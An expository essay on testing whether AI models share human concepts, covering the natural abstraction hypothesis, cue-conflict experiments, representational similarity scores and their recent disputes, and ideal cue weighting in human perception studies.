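# Testing whether AI models share human abstractions with cue-conflict experiments

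## The question of shared concepts and the idea of a cue conflict

A cue-conflict experiment tests which source of information an observer relies on. The experimenter builds a stimulus in which two sources of information point to different answers, shows it to a person or a machine, and records the answer. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus, have long used such conflicts to study human sight and hearing. Researchers now also run these experiments on artificial neural networks, often with people doing the same task for comparison. Some of the interest comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, where researchers want to know whether these systems have human concepts or merely give the answers a human would give to the usual questions.

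### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the most developed case for expecting shared concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has compact high-level summaries which many kinds of learner, including humans, come to use as concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) splits the hypothesis into three parts.

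The first part, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away, in space or time, is much smaller than a full description of the system. When balls bounce in a closed box, chaos soon wipes out all information about their initial state except what the physics conserves: the total energy, the number of balls, and the volume of the box. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second part, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of other learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

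*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) distinguishes the claim about learners from the further claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes the abstractions. This distinction is useful because a theorem about the mathematics does not establish what real learners do.

Wentworth proposed a different experiment for each part. The test for abstractability was to simulate something in fine detail and check whether only a small amount of information survives at a distance. An early calculation of this kind compared two distant regions, each with 110 variables, in a randomly wired network. According to a summary in the comments on the 2021 post, the information linking the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. The result supports the first part but provides almost no evidence about the second, since people have no concepts for pieces of a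 random network.

Comparing a trained model with people tests whether one kind of learner, trained in one way, learned the same abstractions as humans, which is a small part of convergence. The comparison would bear on human-compatibility only if someone had first worked out, independently of people, what the natural summaries are, which is hard for something like a cat.

### Why it would help

Wentworth cares about shared concepts for a practical reason. People's wants involve trees, cars and other people, and nobody can describe those wants in terms of particles. If a model already has the human concept of a tree, an engineer only has to find it and point at it. The same summary in the comments says that shared concepts would help people "aim" AI systems at the right goal and look inside a system to work out what it is doing.

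Wentworth concedes that an AI given an exact specification of "a strawberry on a plate" would put a strawberry on a plate, but might still take over the world in the process. Sharing a concept with an AI therefore removes one kind of misunderstanding but doesn't settle what is safe to ask for.

### The objection from similar learners

When learners share concepts, it may be only because the learners themselves are similar. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay written in reply to the hypothesis, argues this with thought experiments that change one thing at a time. If two otherwise identical systems have different cameras, one colour and one black-and-white, only the first will form the concept "blue". In another example, systems play a game on a six-by-six grid, where the score counts black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A system under pressure to keep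 its program short will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", but a system with memory to spare can list what to do for each of the 36 pixels and needs neither concept. If the game instead rewards a white rim around a black centre, the short-program system will form "rim" and "centre". But if the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

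The objection is stronger for current AI models because they learn from data that people produced. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of things they thought worth photographing, with cameras built for the band of light that human eyes detect. Language models learn from human writing. The models may therefore agree with one another, and with people, because of this common source. (The same doubt applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a related claim that the internal representations of large models are converging on one model of reality.) Models and people may also share abstractions because their information about the world comes at a similar scale. Temperature and pressure are good summaries for an observer too coarse to follow single molecules, and photographs mostly show the world at the scale at which people handle it.

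Even people, with nearly identical brains, do not always share concepts. One of Wentworth's commenters points to traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by following the position of a third "reference" island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes made the island up.

In a reply under the 2024 essay, Wentworth accepted one of the four conditions, that learners must deal with mostly the same environment, and disputed the other three. Wentworth argued that learners do not need similar sensors, because people cannot see infrared or radio waves and still came to use both concepts as their abilities grew, although the more the sensors differ, the more capable a system has to be before it converges. Wentworth also argued that learners do not need similar constraints or goals, and named a failure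 to converge across different constraints and goals as one of the standard results that would falsify the hypothesis, provided that the systems have reason to acquire fairly general abilities and actually acquire them.

The underlying claim is that any environment offers a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow system picks up a few of them, while a very general one can use nearly all. On this view, a mind can have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of almost-tree concepts it could have instead. A mind's goals and experience influence which abstractions it takes from the set, but not which ones the set contains. A system could also do without natural abstractions, but it would need far more computation or data.

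This reply makes the hypothesis testable in principle but hard to test in practice, because a defender can attribute any difference between a model and people to the model being too narrow. That explanation is reasonable for an image classifier trained only to sort photographs into categories, but it becomes less plausible as models become more general. A lasting difference in a recent general-purpose model should therefore count more heavily against the hypothesis than the same difference in an old classifier. Shared data also makes disagreement more informative than agreement. When a model trained on human photographs agrees with people, the agreement is weak evidence for convergence because the photographs could account for it, whereas disagreement despite the same photographs is harder to explain.

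### Why agreement on ordinary examples is not enough

Suppose one observer sorts animal photographs by outline, and another sorts them by fur without ever taking in the overall shape. Both will label every cat correctly in ordinary photographs, because cat outlines come with cat fur. More ordinary photographs would not reveal this difference, but an object with the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant would, because the first observer would answer "cat" and the second "elephant". A well-known experiment on shape and texture used images of this kind.

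Because the picture has no correct label, the two answers reveal an existing difference between the observers, not an error by either one. *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* starts from the condition that two agents use the same abstraction only if their decisions depend on the same coarse-grained information about the environment. The outline observer and the fur observer fail this condition, and no number of ordinary photographs would have revealed it. The failure also matters outside the laboratory, since a household robot told to let the cat in may leave a hairless cat on the doorstep if it recognizes cats only by their fur.

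The general problem is old. Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different insides. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a difference is harmless. They take two agents who agree in their predictions about two parts of the world. Each agent has an internal variable that accounts for everything linking the two parts. The first agent wants a guarantee that its variable is a function of the second agent's variable, whatever that turns out to be, so that translation is always possible. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee holds exactly when the first agent's variable meets two conditions:

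- Mediation: once the variable is known, neither part carries any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: each part, taken alone, is enough to determine the variable.

Temperature is their standard example. You can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any fair-sized chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, knowing the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant one. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent could use either of the two parts, whole, as its internal variable. The first agent's variable must therefore follow from each part alone. If the theorem's conditions nearly hold, the translation still nearly works.

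In this example, the two parts are outline and fur. Over ordinary photographs, "cat" comes close to meeting both conditions, since either cue identifies the animal and, among cats, the outline tells one little more about the coat. The two observers are then close to the case in the proof, with one keeping track of the outline, the other keeping track of the fur, and "cat" computable from either. But the guarantee covers only the range of cases on which the agents' predictions agree, and that range includes almost no elephant-skinned cats. The redundancy that makes "cat" such a good candidate for a natural abstraction also makes ordinary photographs useless for telling the observers apart, so an experimenter has to break it on purpose.

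### The vocabulary of psychophysics

A cue is a property of a stimulus that carries information about what the observer has to judge. Outline and fur are both cues to an animal's species. A cue conflict is a stimulus in which two cues point to different answers. Unlike the two observers above, most observers use more than one cue, so experimenters speak of a cue's weight, meaning its share of the influence on the response. The outline observer puts all the weight on outline, but most people looking at a real animal would put some on fur too.

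A cue's reliability is how precisely that cue alone determines the answer for a given observer, and it is easy to confuse with the cue's weight. At dusk the fur blurs while the outline stays sharp against the sky, so outline becomes the more reliable cue and a sensible observer gives it more weight. The standard for sensible weighting is the ideal observer, a mathematical model of an observer that combines the available cues with the least possible error.

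A person and a model can therefore weigh cues differently for two reasons. The model may perceive fine texture better than the person does and so rely more on fur, which is a difference in perception. Or each cue alone may be as informative to the model as to the person, but the model still weighs them differently, which would be stronger evidence against shared concepts. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how well the person and the model use each cue on its own, before putting the cues in conflict.

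One answer to one picture is a crude measurement, so experimenters vary the strength of a cue in steps. For example, they might morph the outline gradually from a cat, at 0, to an elephant, at 100, show each step many times, and plot how often the observer answers "elephant". The resulting curve, called a psychometric function, is usually S-shaped, low at the cat end and high at the elephant end. A steep slope between the two ends means that a small change of outline is enough to switch the answer, so outline is a reliable cue for this observer. A threshold is the stimulus strength at which the observer reaches an agreed level of performance, such as three right answers out of four. The point of equal preference is the step at which the observer gives the two answers equally often.

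The point of equal preference can be used to measure the strength of one cue in units of another. Suppose an observer who uses both cues switches at 50 when every object in the series has a plain plastic surface. The experimenter then gives the whole series elephant skin, and the observer switches at 30, because the skin already counts towards "elephant" and the outline can look less like an elephant's. For this observer, elephant skin is worth 20 steps of outline. An observer who used only the outline would still switch at 50, while one who used only the surface would answer "elephant" at every step, giving a flat curve.

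### Categories, evidence and internal code

Two observers can share a concept in at least three senses. They may sort the world into the same categories, use the same evidence to sort it, or have the same internal code, meaning the pattern of activity in neurons or artificial units that represents the result. Any of these can be present without the others.

A blind cat owner and a sighted one share the category "cat" but use largely different evidence, since the blind owner knows the animal by sound and touch. Wentworth gives a related case in the comments on the 2021 post. When people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they took this as a new fact about trees, not as proof that the things in the forest had never been trees. A concept can stay the same while the evidence people use for it changes, so the fur observer may have the human category after all. If the observer changes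 its answer to "cat" when the grey object purrs, it has the human category and judged too quickly. If it still answers "elephant" when every other sign is against it, its categories differ from ours. A cue conflict directly measures which evidence an observer uses, but showing whether it shares our categories takes follow-up tests like this one.

Behaviour reveals even less about a system's internal code. Two outline observers may compute the same answer by different means, much as two programs can sort the same list differently. Wentworth states that the hypothesis concerns the structures a system uses internally, and that two systems could match in every visible prediction and action without sharing them, so experiments on behaviour alone cannot settle the hypothesis in that form. Examining the internal code directly can also mislead. Outline and fur vary together across ordinary photographs,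 so the outline observer and the fur observer may have very similar internal responses, with the cats in one group and the elephants in another, even though one observer grouped them by shape and the other by skin.

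## What similarity scores measure and what they miss

Most comparisons of internal codes produce a single number, called a representational similarity score. An experimenter shows the same stimuli to two systems, records how the units inside each respond, and calculates how alike the responses are. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of methods for calculating such a score at over 100. Much of the evidence that AI models are converging on shared concepts consists of these scores. They are convenient because they work for any two systems that can respond to the same stimuli, including a monkey and a neural network. Whether they can be used to distinguish the outline observer from the fur observer depends on the stimuli.

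### How three common scores work

Suppose an experimenter shows $n$ images to two systems and records the first system's responses in a table $X$ and the second's in a table $Y$. Each table has one row per image and one column per unit. A given row belongs to the same image in both tables, but unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units. The three scores below therefore compare how each system relates the images to one another.

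Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, takes three steps:

1. In the first system, calculate how dissimilar the responses to each pair of images are, for example as the distance between the two rows. Enter the results in a square table $D_X$, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
2. Do the same in the second system to get $D_Y$.
3. Correlate the matching entries of the two matrices, counting each pair of images once:

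$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(D_X(i,j),\,D_Y(i,j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Wu and colleagues use Spearman's correlation for $\rho$, which depends only on rank order. Say one system puts a cat at distance 2 from a dog, the dog at 3 from a horse, and the cat at 4 from the horse. If a second system puts the same pairs at distances 10, 20 and 25, the order is the same, so the RSA score is a perfect 1.

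Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes the sizes of these relations into account. In its common linear form, the experimenter first subtracts each column's mean from that column and then calculates

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ measures how strongly one unit in the second system rises and falls with one unit in the first across the images. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries over all pairs of units, and the denominator scales the total so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

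Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances once it has used them to find neighbours. For each image $i$, the experimenter lists the $k$ images with the most similar responses in the first system, calls this list $P_i$, makes the same kind of list, $Q_i$, for the second system, and counts the images that appear on both. The score is the total count divided by the largest total possible:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lvert P_1\cap Q_1\rvert+\lvert P_2\cap Q_2\rvert+\dots+\lvert P_n\cap Q_n\rvert}{nk}$$

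With $k=10$, a score of 0.3 means that the two systems share, on average, three of each image's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated systems would share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ by chance, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 images.

### A shape observer and a texture observer

Let observer A encode only an object's shape, as one number $s_i$ for image $i$, and let observer B encode only its texture, as one number $t_i$. Each table now has a single column. After centring, $Y^{\top}X$ is just the sum of the products $s_it_i$, and the formula for CKA becomes

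$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i t_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2\;\sum_i t_i^2}=r^2$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between shape and texture across the images. Nothing about the observers is left in the formula except the cues they encode.

Observer A sees only shape, and observer B sees only texture. Both are shown 80 images: 39 ordinary cats, 39 ordinary elephants, one cat shape with elephant skin and one elephant shape with cat fur. If a cat cue is coded as $-1$ and an elephant cue as $+1$, the cues agree on 78 images and disagree on 2, so $r=(78-2)/80=0.95$ and CKA is about 0.90. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the observers have almost the same internal code, even though they use different cues. If the set instead had 20 images of each of the four combinations, the cues would agree on half the images and disagree on the other half, so $r$ and CKA would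 both be 0 for the same two observers.

A similarity score depends on the stimuli as well as the two systems being compared. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition says that each part of the world alone should be enough to determine the concept, which is the situation in which $r$ is close to 1. The better a category meets this condition, the higher the similarity score between two observers who use different evidence.

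An experimenter can also calculate similarity scores on conflict stimuli instead of ordinary photographs, and there the scores do separate A from B. The experimenter could not tell from a score of 0 between the two observers which one uses shape, but could find out by comparing each observer with the list of shape values. On the balanced set, A scores 1 against that list and B scores 0, so A is the one that uses shape.

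*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, describes simulations in which Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that gave away the category. The network learned to use the patch. They then compared the network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. When they placed the patches far apart for categories that evoked very different responses in the monkeys' neurons, the representational similarity analysis (RSA) score rose. It reached the level of networks trained first on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and then on versions of the training images without patches. Other placements lowered the score. The position of the patches made no difference for a network trained without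 them.

In a simulation, a network that sorted images by an artificial patch matched a monkey brain as well as a network that had to use the pictures. The patches were chosen to produce this effect, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often. But scores also vary between ordinary sets of images. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who compared networks with human brain scans on new images and found much weaker correspondence than earlier studies had. For unfamiliar objects, they found no layer with a high RSA score.

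### The case for convergence and the dispute of 2026

In their 2024 paper "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that models' representations converge more as the models become more capable, even when one model learns from images and another from text. For the main test, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. This is the best-known evidence for something like Wentworth's convergence claim, but it compares models with one another, not with people.

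Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models get higher scores without being more alike. The first comes from their larger number of units. When a layer has many units and the experimenter has few images, some units in one system will covary with units in the other by chance. CKA squares every covariation, so the positive and negative chance covariations cannot cancel, and the chance score grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of images. This ratio was as high as 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. Neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours counted ($k$) and the number of images ($n$).

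The number of layers can also inflate the reported similarity score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers usually try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances of a high score, compared with 100 for two models with 10 layers each.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each image with a random caption and repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores unrelated responses would produce. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed, typically 5%, and rescale the real score $s$:

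$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score no better than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

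Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest where responses vary in many independent directions. The shuffled maximum tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that produced the real maximum. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, and a larger model scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.55. Calibration turns these into 0.17 and 0.11, and the larger model now appears less aligned. Shi and colleagues found the following correlations between language-model size and CKA with vision models, taking the best pair of layers:

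| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. One result also went against the explanation. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed the trend to −0.88.

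A less noticed result in the same paper is more worrying for both sides, because it shows that a conclusion about whether models converge on reality can depend on whether outliers are clipped. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values in the responses before normalizing them. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but without it the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

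Researchers also disagree about what survives calibration. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the scores Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues built a global score that ignores distances. It links all the items in each system into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. This score also rose with capability after calibration, so they argue that models converge globally on which items are related. Shi and colleagues weakened this argument by showing that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global score mostly measures the same thing as the local one.

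Even neighbour overlap depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues went from 1,024 image–caption pairs to a million, still with ten neighbours, and the link between overlap and capability became much weaker. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but stayed nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. Among a thousand pictures, a cat's ten nearest neighbours may be all the other cats, but among a million, both systems would have to pick the same ten cats out of thousands. The original settings are still in use, for instance in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which takes 1,024 pairs from each dataset and counts ten neighbours.

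Agreement on broad groups such as "cat" is not enough to establish the natural abstraction hypothesis, because an observer that relies on outline and one that relies on fur also agree on broad groups.

### High scores without shared learning or organization

Language models can score as more similar to one another before training than after it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another when their weights were random, and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap was also higher before training, at 0.592 against 0.435. If similarity came from learning about the same world, the untrained models should have had little of it. Usama and Chang attribute the high scores before training to the models' shared design, and argue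 that training pushes models apart as each develops its own way of working.

The size of that gap is uncertain. In the same paper's main analysis, the trained models' CKA is 0.830 on problems most models solved and 0.897 on problems most failed, which is about the level of the untrained networks. The safer conclusion is that a CKA of 0.86 between two language models is no evidence that they learned anything in common.

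Usama and Chang also found that pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Similarity was greater on failed problems in science and truthfulness, but the difference was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they offer this as a guess made after seeing the data.

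Networks can also match on common similarity scores and still have different internal organization. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded units for specializing in one digit. Both groups got about 98.5% of the digits right. When ordinary networks were compared with one another, their CKA was 0.976 and their RSA was 0.958. When specialized networks were compared with ordinary ones, CKA was the same and RSA was 0.961.

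Bertram and colleagues then compared the units instead of the images. They mapped each network's units, placing two units close together if they responded to the same stimuli, and measured how well the shape of one map fit another. The ordinary networks scored 0.958 and the specialized networks 0.502. RSA and CKA could not detect this difference because they depend on the distances between images in the whole population's response, and many arrangements of units produce the same distances.

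The difference had some effect on behaviour. On heavily blurred digits, accuracy was 31.8% for the ordinary networks and 28.2% for the specialized ones. That gap is too small, and the task too simple, to conclude that the two groups use different concepts. But blurring the digits did reveal a difference in behaviour that accuracy on ordinary digits and the standard scores had not detected.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

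Many comparisons with people include a fitting step. Researchers don't expect a network's units to have the same relative importance as whatever features people use, so an algorithm reweights and mixes the units to predict human judgments as well as possible. The network that best predicts human judgments on new images is then considered the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure finds the right network when the right answer is known.

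They used a collection of human judgments called THINGS, in which people saw three photographs at a time, drawn from 1,854 pictures of objects, and chose the odd one out. A model does the task by finding the most similar pair and rejecting the third image. If $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of images $b$ and $c$ after fitting, the probability that the model rejects $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

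where $T$ sets how noisy the choices are. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted $T$ so that the models' answers varied as much as people's do. (Predicting one person's choice from the majority of the others succeeds only 67.8% of the time.)

Avitan and Golan then used one fitted network in place of the human participants. They generated artificial judgments from it, refitted all 20 networks to those judgments from scratch, and recorded which one predicted new judgments best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using every network in turn as the source of the judgments. Guessing would identify the source network 5% of the time. The procedure identified it in less than 20% of cases with a few thousand judgments, less than half with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million.

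One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was often mistakenly identified as the source of data that another had produded, and networks whose representations had to change a lot to fit human data were especially hard to identify. These mistakes happened because the fit is so flexible. For a layer with 2,048 units, the full transformation has over four million adjustable numbers, which is enough to make quite different networks behave alike. Avitan and Golan found that less fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. A real study is harder than the simulation because the human visual system is not one of the 20 candidates.

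Similarity scores that involve no fitting distinguish networks better than scores that do. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. They measured how far similarity within families exceeded similarity between families, in units of the scores' spread. The separation was 3.95 for RSA, which involves no fitting, and 2.02 for a score based on unrestricted linear fitting. RSA therefore detects real differences between networks, but the test assumes that models in the same family should be alike, and it does not measure which cues any of them use.

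Avitan and Golan's first suggested improvement is to use stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. If two models differ in how much they rely on shape and texture, those stimuli are cue conflicts.

### Predicting responses or manipulating the stimulus

In 2022, when many vision scientists were describing deep neural networks as the best available models of human vision, Bowers and colleagues argued that only controlled experiments can show that a model and a person see in the same way. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property of an image, keeps the rest the same, and looks at how this affects the response. They contrast this with prediction-based experiments, in which a researcher collects responses to a varied set of images and ranks models by how well they predict them.

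Similarity scores measure correlation, so a high score doesn't show that two systems work the same way. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though their mechanisms are entirely different. Similarly, because shape and texture are correlated in the world, a network's texture units can predict brain responses to shape. Scores that compare answers instead of internal responses, such as error consistency and decision variable correlation, are closer to behaviour but still depend on which images the researcher uses.

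Bowers and colleagues also say that researchers learn little from good predictions. If a model scores 0.6 on a benchmark where 0.8 is the best possible, its designers cannot tell from the gap what to change. They learn more when the model calls a cat-shaped object with elephant skin an elephant, because they then know that they have to work on shape. Benchmarks can also lose this information by averaging. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the primate visual system, included a study with 17 image manipulations and averaged the results over all of them.

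The rankings were also unstable. Brain-Score's comparison with inferior temporal cortex used data from three monkeys. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from an earlier visual area, which ranked it in the top 10, but scored 0.245 on another set from the same area, which ranked it outside the top 110.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that some claims for neural networks were exaggerated and that the behavioural differences are real. But they call any such difference "a snapshot in time", pointing out that networks used to rely on texture and some now have a shape bias similar to that of people. They also defend prediction, arguing that "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted". A theory that cannot take a photograph as input is hard to prove wrong, and for many of the effects on which networks fail, no other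 model that works on images succeeds either.

This reply is a strong argument against the claim that networks can never be good models of human vision. It is a weaker defense of similarity scores, because its evidence of progress on shape and texture comes from a controlled experiment. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because a model has to predict responses to stimuli that an experimenter has manipulated to pass the tests that Bowers and colleagues want.

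In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) compared the parts of an image that people and networks use to identify an object. People marked these parts in an online game that covered about a quarter of ImageNet. They marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars, whereas one network recognized a hare partly by the grass around it. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the match between the regions important to them and those important to people had begun to decline. Linsley and Serre blame the training data and objectives, because adding the human markings to the training brought the networks much closer to people.

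This result is good news for engineers but more ambiguous for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a network that has been shown where people look provides no evidence that learners come to look there on their own. Linsley and Serre hope that more lifelike training, for example on three-dimensional scenes that change over time, would have the same effect without showing the network where people look. If it did, that would support the hypothesis.

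## How cue weights are defined and measured

Psychophysicists separate what an observer perceives from how it weighs cues by testing the observer on each cue alone, calculating how much weight each cue deserves, and comparing that with the weight the observer gives it.

### The best way to combine two estimates

Suppose an observer has to say where a mark lies on a line that runs from 0 to 1, using a picture of the line and a written description. Each source gives an estimate with some random error. Call the estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and their error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and assume that each estimate is right on average and that the errors are independent. A weighted average $\hat{s}=wx_1+(1-w)x_2$ is then also right on average, whatever $w$ is, and its variance is

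$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Each cue's weight is therefore its reliability, the inverse of its variance, as a share of the total reliability. Putting this weight back into the variance gives

$$\sigma_{12}^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

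which is always smaller than either variance alone.

If the picture has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.04 and the text has one of 0.08, the text's variance is four times as large, so the weights are 0.8 for the picture and 0.2 for the text. If the picture puts the mark at 0.50 and the text puts it at 0.60, the best answer is $0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.60=0.52$. Blurring the picture until its typical error is 0.16 leaves the text with a quarter of the picture's variance, so the weights reverse and the best answer becomes 0.58. An observer who applies the same rule to the blurred picture will therefore move from 0.52 to 0.58, and one who still answers 0.52 is ignoring the blur.

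Combining the cues improves precision only modestly. With the sharp picture, the combined error is 0.036, compared with 0.04 for the picture alone. The gain is largest when the two cues are equally reliable, and even then the error falls by only a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%.

### Vision, touch and hearing

In older experiments, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and they perceived its shape almost entirely as it looked. But when people judged how rough a surface was, touch counted about as much as sight. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that inverse-variance weighting explains both results.

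Four people judged the height of a horizontal ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw the ridge as a pattern of dots in depth and felt it between finger and thumb through two force-feedback devices. Because the ridge was simulated, its seen and felt heights could differ. On each trial, the participants examined two ridges for one second each and chose the taller one.

Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. Their threshold was the extra height a ridge needed for people to judge it taller 84% of the time. For touch, this was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For vision, it was 4% with a clean image and rose to 20% as they scattered the image's dots in depth. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so they can replace them in the formula for the weights. The predicted weight for vision is about 0.82 with the clean image and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

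In the main experiment, one ridge had seen and felt heights that differed by up to 6 mm, and the other had no conflict. If $S_V$ and $S_H$ are the seen and felt heights of the conflicting ridge, and $M$ is the height of the consistent ridge that seemed equally tall, then the visual weight is

$$w_V=\frac{M-S_H}{S_V-S_H}$$

For example, if a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall seemed as tall as one that looked and felt 57 mm tall, vision had a weight of 5/6. The measured weights and combined thresholds were both close to the predictions. Ernst and Banks gave no feedback, and none of the four people noticed the conflicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have set their weights within the one second they saw and felt the ridge.

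The brain may not need to calculate variances to do this. Suppose one group of neurons responds to seen height and another to felt height, each with a peak of activity at its estimate. Multiplying the two patterns gives a combined peak nearer the sharper one. Noise in the image flattens the visual pattern, so the combined peak moves towards the touch estimate.

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, found the same reversal with flashes of light and clicks. People located the click with an error of about 6°, and the light with an error of 1° to 20°, depending on how blurred it was. The position they reported followed the click when the light was most blurred, and followed the light when it was small and sharp. The latter effect is why a ventriloquist's dummy appears to speak.

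An observer's weights can match the prediction even if the observer doesn't combine cues. An observer who used only the picture on 80% of trials and only the text on the other 20% would also average 0.52, but the answers would be more scattered than if the observer had combined the two every time. The variance therefore has to match the prediction too. Where sight and hearing were about equally precise, Alais and Burr's six participants had thresholds 1.425 times lower with both cues than the average for one cue, compared with a predicted 1.414.

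### Where people depart from the ideal

People don't always fit the prediction this well. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues repeated the light-and-click experiment with 36 people and a preregistered analysis plan (*Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, 2019). They adjusted the blur for each person until sight and hearing were about equally precise. The variance with both cues was as predicted, but people gave vision more weight than predicted, and the excess was statistically significant in 20 of the 36.

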